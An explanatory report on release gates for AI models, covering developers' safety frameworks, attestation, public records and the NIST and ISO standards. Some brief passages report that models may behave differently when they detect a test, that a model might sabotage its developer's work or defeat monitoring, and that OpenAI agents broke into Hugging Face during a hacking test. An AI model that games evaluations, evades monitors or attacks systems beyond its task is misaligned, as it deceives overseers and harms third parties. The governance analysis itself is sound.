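# Release gates, attestation and public records: what rules and standards require before an AI model is released

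## What is a release decision, and what are gates, attestations and public records?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A release decision is the decision to make a model available to a wider group than before, such as the developer's own staff, a few partner firms, paying customers, or anyone who wants to download it. One model usually goes through several such decisions, which may be days or months apart.

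Until recently, developers made release decisions alone, under their own rules if they had any. Many now follow published policies, and lawmakers in several places have begun to attach legal duties to the release of the most capable models. Comparing these arrangements requires defining a few terms, because engineers, lawyers and standards bodies use the same words differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that began with a mandate from governments, defines "deployment" as putting an AI system into operation. A system here is a model together with its surroundings, such as a chat window and content filters. The report defines "model release" as making the trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. A release decision in the broad sense covers both, along with use inside the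 company that made the model.

### From internal use to published weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. For most purposes, four forms of release, ordered by reach, are enough.

The narrowest kind of release is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model only within the company. It is a release in the sense that people start working with a model that was previously under development, often in a version with fewer restrictions than customers will ever see. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model read proprietary code or launch training runs. Developers may also test internal models less. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls it unclear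 whether developers assess internal systems as they assess the ones they sell, and warns that they may discover faults only after something has failed. Lawyers have not settled whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

The next group is trusted partners, whom the developer selects, perhaps to test the model or to use a capability too risky for general sale. Solaiman calls this kind of selection "gating" and notes that access spreads beyond the selected group because users share screens and passwords, and those who hold the weights can send them to others.

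With hosted access, customers or the public can use the model while its weights stay on servers that the developer controls. People reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The developer can watch for suspicious use, limit the number of requests and close accounts. Toby Shevlane named this way of providing capabilities "structured access", and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) attributes its appeal to the power to enforce rules of use, monitor use and revoke access.

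When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own machines. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes downloads open to anyone from gated ones, and models with only published weights from fully open models, whose source code and training data are also public. Published weights let outside researchers examine a model far more thoroughly than an API does, but they also let anyone who has them remove the model's content filters.

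The developer can reverse the first three forms by switching the model off, provided the weights have never left its control. It cannot recall published weights, because it cannot reach the copies. A leak can therefore make a reversible release irreversible. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before publishing the weights, but Solaiman reports that someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Switching a model off also doesn't undo the effects of past use. A customer may already have trained a smaller model to imitate its outputs, and an internal model with permission to change code may already have changed some.

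This is why the order of the steps matters. A developer that starts with hosted access can learn from a mistake and correct it, but one that starts by publishing weights doesn't have that chance. The evidence should therefore be stronger before publishing weights than before any other step.

### The seven parts of a release gate

A release gate is a rule that a model may not be released until stated evidence meets a stated criterion and a named party agrees. The phrase appears in some policy writing. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed "release gate regulation", under which a public regulator would authorise the deployment of potentially high-risk models. A gate can also be a company's own rule. Whoever writes the rule has to decide seven things, and the table shows these decisions for an invented developer that wants to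 sell hosted access to a model its staff already use.

| Part | What it fixes | In the invented gate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that brings the rule into play | Anyone outside the company is about to get access to a new or retrained model |
| Evidence | What the decider must have in hand | Results of a test in which specialists send the final version 200 requests for help with breaking into computers |
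| Criterion | The result that is good enough | The model gives usable help in no more than 2 of the 200 cases |
| Decider | The party that must agree | The head of safety, who has no sales targets |
| Default when evidence is missing | What happens if results are late, incomplete or out of date | No release |
| Consequence of failure | What follows a bad result | The model stays inside the company until the developer has strengthened its safeguards and the specialists have repeated the test with fresh requests |
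| Record | What remains afterwards | A dated statement of the version, the score and the decision, which the developer keeps online for ten years |

Even this toy example shows how gates can fail. Its trigger comes too late to catch dangers that arise while the model is used internally. If the trigger had covered only "new" models, the developer could have retrained an old one and released it untested.

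The test in the second row is an evaluation, a systematic assessment of what a model can do, how it behaves or how easily someone can misuse it. In red-teaming, the testers act as adversaries and look for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues urge caution about such results because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently when tested. They add that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or limited access.

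Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model. They include training it to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring of accounts, and security around the weights. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is the residual risk, and the invented gate measures a small part of it. Two failures in 200 is 1 per cent, but even if the requests were a random sample of what attackers ask, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3.6 per cent. The requests are not a random sample, because attackers rephrase until something works. A developer that could tolerate a true rate of at most 1 per cent would need a stricter pass mark or a much larger test. Risk managers call the allowance for such errors a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum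 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for one and that developers often leave it out.

For many risks, no single score is enough, so a developer may write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in older industries have long written safety cases, which let whoever decides on release examine each step of the reasoning instead of one number. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method transfers easily to AI. A safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and where hazards are numerous and hard to model, a well-made argument may give false confidence.

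The default matters more than its place in the table suggests, because if nobody has set one, the model will probably be released on the planned date whether or not the evidence is complete. Suppose the specialists fall ill and the test is only half finished by that date. A default of "no release" leaves the developer with any losses from the delay, while the opposite default exposes the public to risks that the rest of the test might have revealed. Belfield's proposal leans towards waiting, since it would let a regulator demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training whenever the results failed to demonstrate acceptable safety. He specifies the evidence (independent evaluations), the decider and the consequences of failure, but his criterion, "acceptably safe and secure", would need much more detail before anyone could apply it.

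### Attestation, and the other thing called attestation

If the invented developer passes its own test and tells its customers so, that statement is an attestation. Standards bodies defined the term for testing and inspecting products of all sorts. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines attestation as the issue of a statement, based on a decision, "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". The requirements may be detailed or general, but somebody must have stated them. "We believe this model is safe" is therefore not an attestation unless the developer says what counts as safe.

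The value of an attestation depends heavily on who makes it. ISO/IEC calls an attestation by the product's provider a declaration, or first-party attestation. Certification is a third-party attestation, made by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. Work by an external body still counts as first-party if that body acts for the provider and under its control. An AI developer that pays a consultancy to test its model, and decides what the consultancy may look at and say, has therefore still produced a declaration. Second-party assessment, by those with a user's interest in the product, falls between the two. ISO/IEC's examples include purchasers and regulators that protect consumers, and it has no special word for an attestation from them.

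An attestation also has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and it does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. The body that issued it can suspend it temporarily or withdraw it permanently, for instance because the product no longer meets the requirements. A certificate can always be withdrawn, even after a model's weights have been released, when it may no longer be possible to withdraw the model itself.

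A second kind of attestation, used in computer science, is cryptographic attestation, a digitally signed claim about a file or a computation that others can verify by machine. In a simple case, the developer computes a short fingerprint of the file of weights, which would change if anybody altered the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key and a copy of the file can then quickly confirm that the copy is the one the key's holder signed, without trusting whoever passed it along. Other methods sign claims about which program ran on which chip. The check does not show whether the model is dangerous or whether the claim was true when it was signed, since a developer can sign a false test score as easily as a true one. The two kinds of attestation work best together, with a person or body answerable for the judgement and a signature that ties it to one particular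 file.

### What makes a document a public record

A public record is a dated, retained document or register entry that outsiders can use to learn what was decided and why. A company's launch-day statement that its new model is the safest it has built is an announcement, not a public record.

The date lets a reader compare the decision with what the developer knew at the time. The model version matters because developers update models without renaming them, and a test of the March model may reveal little about the June one. Retention means keeping the document and its earlier versions for a known period, so that nobody can quietly rewrite the grounds after an accident. The grounds are the evidence, the criterion and the decider's reason for thinking the evidence met the criterion. The record has to omit some details, such as a full account of how a model helped with a weapon, because they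 would be dangerous to publish, but it can state that they exist and who has seen them.

The closest thing developers have to a public record is the system card, a document they publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A good system card gives much of the grounds for the release decision. Whether it counts as a public record depends mainly on whether it also identifies the model version and stays available unaltered. The EU's Code of Practice has developers give their reasons for going ahead with a release, as Ziosi and colleagues note, but the report containing those reasons goes to the regulator, so it is not a public record.

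In ISO/IEC's scheme, a decision concludes that the developer has or has not shown that the requirements are met, but an attestation can only be positive. A register of attestations therefore lists only models that passed. Two developers could each have ten approvals on file, even if one had rejected five other models and the other had never rejected any. An outsider who sees only the approvals cannot tell whether a gate ever stops a model or is just a formality, so it matters a great deal whether the record includes the models that did not pass.

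### From GPT-2 to binding law

The practice is recent. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Solaiman describes the time between such stages as a chance to do research and watch for malicious users. The idea does not include a pass mark. The release caused some debate, and limited access to language models became more common in the following years, especially at large companies. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, which described harmful behaviour that testers had drawn out of early versions and what the company had done about it. According to Bengio and colleagues, publishing such results has since become common.

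In September 2023, companies began to publish written rules called safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. In the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies, nine of which set out conditions for halting a deployment. These were all promises that the companies had made and could revise.

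Some earlier laws covered the subject, and China had regulated generative AI before the Seoul summit. But binding duties for the most capable models took shape in the West in 2025. The EU's AI Act had entered into force in 2024, and its obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In September, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents. Most of these duties concern what a developer must assess, write down and disclose. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found no established way for anyone else to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

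## How do developers' own frameworks decide whether a model may be released?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each use their own safety framework to decide whether to release their most capable models. The idea for such frameworks came from METR, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one.

Under these frameworks, the developer usually picks out a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for each, the level at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It then tests the model. If the model falls below every threshold, the developer can release it with ordinary protections. If the model reaches one, the developer can release it only after putting the stronger safeguards in place and satisfying itself that they work.

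### Thresholds and what they set off

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

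At the High level, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI would revise its rules as a result.

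Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types that could cause a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Another concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and that have so much access, that they could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. The last concerns the automation of research, above all AI research. None of the thresholds covers cyberattacks, although Anthropic had kept them under assessment in the previous year's policy.

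For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do. For known weapons, it plans to keep at least its existing "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, checks on trusted users and security around the weights. For the industry, it recommends more generally that a developer make a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation for known weapons, but it declines to make a unilateral, unconditional promise to follow the recommendations as a whole.

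### From test results to a signature

OpenAI begins with automated tests. Each has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and tools available, because an attacker might get past the refusals. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

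For a model over a threshold, OpenAI also compiles a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk. The advisory group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones. The group has no veto, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

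The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misbehaving models inside the company, but objected that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that the safeguards work. Without that, the critique argued, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is a good one, because two advisory groups could read the same Safeguards Report and make opposite recommendations without either breaking the rule.

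The table gives Anthropic's procedure twice because it has changed a great deal in a short time. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was version 2.2, the last before the February 2026 rewrite. In both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, make the decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, also in the table, is a body of trustees separate from the board of directors.

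| Part of the gate | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model notably more capable than the last one to undergo full testing, or six months of accumulated improvements | Every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when a significantly more capable model goes public | Any new or changed deployment that might reach a threshold and that no existing Safeguards Report covers |
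| Evidence | Capability Report; Safeguards Report if the model needs stronger protection | Risk Report on all public models and some internal ones | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report if the model is over a threshold |
| Criterion | The model is far enough below the thresholds, or the required safeguards are in place | The benefits justify the risks | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
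| Decider | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who tell the board and the Trust before going ahead | The same two people, who tell the board and the Trust afterwards; both bodies must approve if the case depends heavily on other developers' risks | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |
| Default when evidence is missing | Treat the model as over the threshold | No general default | The advisory group can ask for more tests |
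| Consequence of failure | Interim protections; failing those, withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models if security falls short | A duty to delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors; otherwise at Anthropic's discretion | No deployment at High; no further development at Critical |
| Record | Key materials, with sensitive details removed | Public Risk Report that discloses each redaction | Scope of tests, results and reasons for deployment, redacted or summarised where necessary |

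The first row shows a change in what prompts an assessment. Under version 2.2, a new and notably stronger model triggered one. Under version 3.4, the main document, the Risk Report, is published on a schedule, and Anthropic notes that it will not publish one with each release. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant deployment decisions, and a big enough jump in capability requires a separate published analysis, though Anthropic itself determines whether the jump is big enough.

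Google DeepMind's gate depends more openly on internal judgement. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, identifies capability levels at which models could pose severe risks. The company commits to watching for those levels throughout a model's life, planning its response in advance and involving outsiders "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version, considers it an improvement overall, mainly because it adds capability levels and calls for better protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But the reviewers find the new governance section thin and see little accountability to anyone outside the company.

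Meta updated its rules in April 2026, when it released its model Muse Spark. Meta says its Advanced AI Scaling Framework consists of threat models, evaluation protocols and deployment thresholds, and reports that it tested Muse Spark before and after applying safeguards. Testing twice is sensible because the first result shows what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards, and the second gives some idea of the remaining risk.

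Each of these frameworks differs somewhat from the company's plan for obeying the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its duties in California and the EU, and Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A company can therefore loosen its voluntary rules without necessarily changing the document it wrote for regulators.

### One score, four decisions

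The wording of a threshold can matter as much as its number. An invented developer, for example, scores its models from 0 to 100 on help with a dangerous task and sets its threshold at 50. A new model scores 44. Because the test has a limited number of questions, the developer puts a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 6 points around that score. It also allows 5 points for later improvements in elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability), because it expects people to get more out of the model after release through better prompts, extra software tools or further training.

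| Stated rule | Figure to compare with 50 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Use the score itself | 44 | Below the threshold |
| Add the allowance for elicitation | 44 + 5 = 49 | Below, by one point |
| Use the top of the interval | 44 + 6 = 50 | Over if the rule is "50 or more", below if it is "more than 50" |
| Use the top of the interval and add the allowance | 44 + 6 + 5 = 55 | Over the threshold |

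For the same model and test results, the first rule lets the developer release the model with ordinary protections, while the last requires it to install stronger safeguards before release.

The difference between the rules matters. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the developer knows nothing else about the model, there is about a 2.5 per cent chance that the model's true score today is above 50. If better elicitation adds 5 points, that chance rises to about 37 per cent. A longer test would not help much, because the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. To get under the threshold by the last rule, the developer would have to cut the 6 points to less than 1, which would take more than 36 times as many questions.

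Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came closest to the last rule. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after foreseeable improvements in widely available techniques, and it included some headroom in case someone stole or modified the model. If it could not show this, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. A score of 44 with these uncertainties would probably have meant stronger safeguards.

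Yet Anthropic never settled how large the buffer should be. Its first policy set a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale between the model and the danger level. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it judged the science of evaluation too immature to determine the right size. At the same time, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

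OpenAI's response to the same score is harder to predict. The company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people will eventually get a model to do, and it commits to accounting for that uncertainty, but it gives no formula for doing so. If the score fixed in advance were 50, a result of 44 would not cross it, and the advisory group could either recommend no further action or ask for a deep dive. Under version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic does not name specific tests in advance for most thresholds because it thinks it cannot yet do so usefully, so the outcome in this example would depend on the argument in its Risk Report.

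### What Anthropic's version 3.0 removed

From 2023, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, effective on 24 February 2026, left that promise out. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say the change that worried them most was the loss of the implied commitment to pause.

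Anthropic dropped other commitments too. Version 2.2 had named the safeguards for the next level of capability and a further tier, ASL-4, which Anthropic had never fully defined. The company now specifies only the next step. It had also committed to protecting the weights of its most advanced models against theft by states. That standard, roughly the fourth of the security levels defined by the research institute RAND, is now a recommendation to the industry, as is the idea that a developer should argue in detail that a model able to automate AI research is safe. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

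Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. In version 3.4, Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The second reason is that the old policy gave staff a motive not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold, because that conclusion could bring very costly safeguards or even a halt.

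Anthropic offers disclosure in place of the promise. It publishes a Risk Report that covers its public models together, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and it has to explain there why the benefits justify the remaining risks. It also sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and will grade itself on them, but it does not treat them as binding. Anthropic accepts outside review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model able to automate AI research, and the Trust can request a review at any time.

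Williams and Freund were hostile to the rewrite at first but came to mildly favour it. They had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they think it is better for a company to be open about its limits than to maintain a promise it would break under pressure. They also value the attention to internal models. But they object that a pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it required a sacrifice, and that a report in which the company calls the risk high but defends the release will not have the same effect. They add that other companies may copy the weaker commitment but not the disclosure, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also argue that if collective action really is the obstacle, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation.

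The collective action argument is serious, and it can explain why a company would refuse to stop training while its rivals continue. But version 2.2 required the chief executive to tell the board about a decision before going ahead, and the argument cannot explain why he should now do so afterwards, since giving the board a day's notice would not put the company at a disadvantage. Williams and Freund make a similar point when they suggest that Anthropic could require the board to sign off on models above a certain level of capability, which would disadvantage it little.

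### When a competitor moves first

The old promise always had exceptions. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. A footnote in the second version widened the exception. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own and would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund report that many readers took the promise to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

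OpenAI's exception is in the main text and is narrower in one respect, because the other developer must already have developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may reduce its own requirements if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

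These arguments are about marginal risk, the danger that one model adds when others are already available. If developer A's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60, A could go down to 70 and still be the more protective of the two. Only the condition about overall risk prevents this, and A might well argue that it meets the condition because anyone with bad intentions can use the rival's model. This depends on how easily attackers can switch, which A has an interest in overestimating.

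OpenAI also considers competitors' models in ordinary release decisions. When its advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from models that other companies have already deployed. Public acknowledgement is required only under the formal exception, and the framework doesn't make clear when a comparison with competitors is important enough to require that acknowledgement.

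Anthropic's current policy uses the comparison in the opposite direction, starting from a lower set of promises and committing the company to do more in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. This commitment ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will delay until it matches their precautions. If a single competitor has found a much better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

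Both duties to delay apply only if Anthropic has strong knowledge of what its competitors are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. In those cases, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic's best judgement, and the company may well have no duty to delay.

Version 3.4 does contain one stronger check. If a marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, so two people can no longer settle the matter alone. If Anthropic also considers the industry-wide risk high, it must describe the competition, explain how the comparison affected its assessment and report what it has done to warn the public. These conditions are demanding, but the policy doesn't specify who determines that the argument played a "major" role, and it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer,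 one of those two people, responsible for interpreting its terms.

### What happened when models tested the rules

Anthropic found that it had breached its policy in a few small ways during the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, which could make a model look less capable than it was. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then moved to a six-month interval between tests and made the rules more flexible. It also published the lapses, which outsiders could hardly have discovered otherwise.

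Claude Opus 4.6 was harder to judge. One threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to do the entire job of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective assessment than it would like. The written default was to treat a model as over the threshold if Anthropic could not make the case that it was below, but Anthropic considered that it had made that case. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than the previous one.

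This report contained part of the argument that would have been required if the model had crossed the threshold, so the practical difference may have been small. But the verdict was a judgement about a test that no longer produced clear results. Two weeks later, Anthropic introduced version 3.0, which replaced this threshold and the one above it with a single threshold at the higher level.

That new threshold has also been hard to define. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will count it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons plausibly related to automated research. The company defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings what previously took two. If a year's progress used to be worth a ninefold increase in computing power, it would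 now have to be worth an 81-fold increase.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that, for this threshold, it compares the overall pace of progress with the earlier pace, not the pace it would have had without AI. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to half its earlier pace, and that AI doubles it. Overall progress is then as fast as before, so the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch runaway acceleration, and a steady trend gives less reason to expect it.

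UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that in November METR published a study which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. This finding does very little to establish whether Anthropic is near its threshold, because the company's definition compares progress with past progress, while the study, as UNN describes it, concerns the contribution that AI makes.

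OpenAI's most serious test so far was over the cybersecurity capabilities of its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from several days of internal tests and the views of experts. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named Astra the first model at the Critical cyber level, and it began to roll the model out two days later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

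The written rule had some effect. OpenAI tested for an ability it had defined in advance, told the public about an unwelcome result within a day, and held back the dangerous part of the model. But the rule could not have settled whether those precautions were enough. The 2025 framework requires a halt at Critical capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Any standard Astra met in September did not come from that text. A reader of the framework in July would have known that a Critical finding should stop development, but could not have predicted a restricted release less than four weeks after the first warning.

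At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although it no longer promises to do so. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that no safety incident caused the delay. According to UNN, the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress by January.

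Version 3.4 did not require these steps for the reasons Amodei gave. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit, as the company had made explicit in April. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its policy required, which counts against the view that dropping the promise would make a pause unlikely. This discretion is still much weaker than a gate, because Anthropic had gone public on 19 November and faced investors who wanted new products, and being "satisfied" in January is not a criterion that anyone else can check.

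### Use inside the company

One of the changes Anthropic made in November was a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop later ones. The wait is meant to slow a process in which each model speeds up work on the next. That process can happen entirely inside the company, so a rule that applies only when customers get access would not cover it, and a model might already have helped to build its successor before its public release.

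OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to some models before release. It covers an internal agent only if the agent is a substantial advance in capability. A model that reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, partly because it might be able to defeat the monitoring that OpenAI relies on. The High thresholds in the other two areas don't carry this requirement.

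Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy governs internal use mainly by requiring disclosure afterwards. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must also consider whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. A model that can do research on its own could do a lot in 30 days, and the period begins only when Anthropic makes the determination.

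The 14-day wait is stricter in that it comes before use, but it is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. UNN attributes the difference to commercial pressure, though Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. As reported, the measure sets a delay but no result that a model must achieve before the delay ends. Amodei has called for rules that would go further, including stronger risk assessments for models in internal use and mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations.

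## What do technical standards say about the decision to release?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the other developers wrote their safety frameworks for themselves. Standards bodies and government agencies also publish rules that any organisation can adopt, and these are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Several cover the point at which an AI system goes into use. They give considerable guidance on what evidence to gather and what to record, but leave the criterion for release almost entirely to the organisation.

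### Two chances to stop in NIST's framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out what a system is for and whom it might affect. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it acts on the findings. NIST says this work should continue throughout a system's life.

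An organisation that follows the framework can decide against release at two points. The first is at the end of Map, when NIST says the organisation should know enough about the system's impacts to make a "go/no-go decision" about designing, developing or deploying it. The second is Manage 1.1, when the organisation uses the test results to determine whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the framework's playbook, advises organisations to weigh the system's risks against its benefits and to consider whether AI is the right solution.

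Under Manage 1.2 to 1.4 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the organisation ranks the risks, decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the most important ones, and documents the residual risk to buyers and users. None of these clauses sets a limit on acceptable risk. NIST calls that limit the organisation's risk tolerance and expects it to depend on industry practice, the organisation's values and the law. The framework advises organisations to halt development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks, but each organisation judges whether its risks are catastrophic.

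Manage 1.1 suits a system built for one job better than it suits a frontier model. A hospital can say what its X-ray-reading software is for, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and much of the danger comes from uses its developer never intended. Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating such misuse immature. They also note that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when the stakes are high and the uncertainty is large. If a developer can say only that the chance of a disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, the expected harm varies by a factor of 1,000, so the same benefits could justify a release at one end of the range and fall far short at the other.

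NIST is updating the framework and will revise the playbook afterwards. In 2025 it circulated outlines for two "zero drafts", early texts that it hopes standards bodies will develop further. One is on testing and evaluation, and the other is on documenting datasets and models. Both could improve the evidence behind a decision under Manage 1.1, but an organisation would still need to decide what result is good enough.

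### Release criteria in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), sets requirements for the policies, roles, procedures and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work, which together make up its management system. Organisations can be certified against the standard. An annex lists controls, two of which directly concern release.

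Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to document how it will verify and validate a system and to specify criteria for doing so. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. Under control A.6.2.5, the organisation must document a deployment plan and ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment. AvISO, a British consultancy that advises companies on ISO standards, says these requirements can include passing tests, reaching performance targets, completing user trials and getting management sign-off. The plan should also take into account whether the organisation deploys the software and the model separately. This is useful because a developer can replace the model behind an app without changing how the app looks to users.

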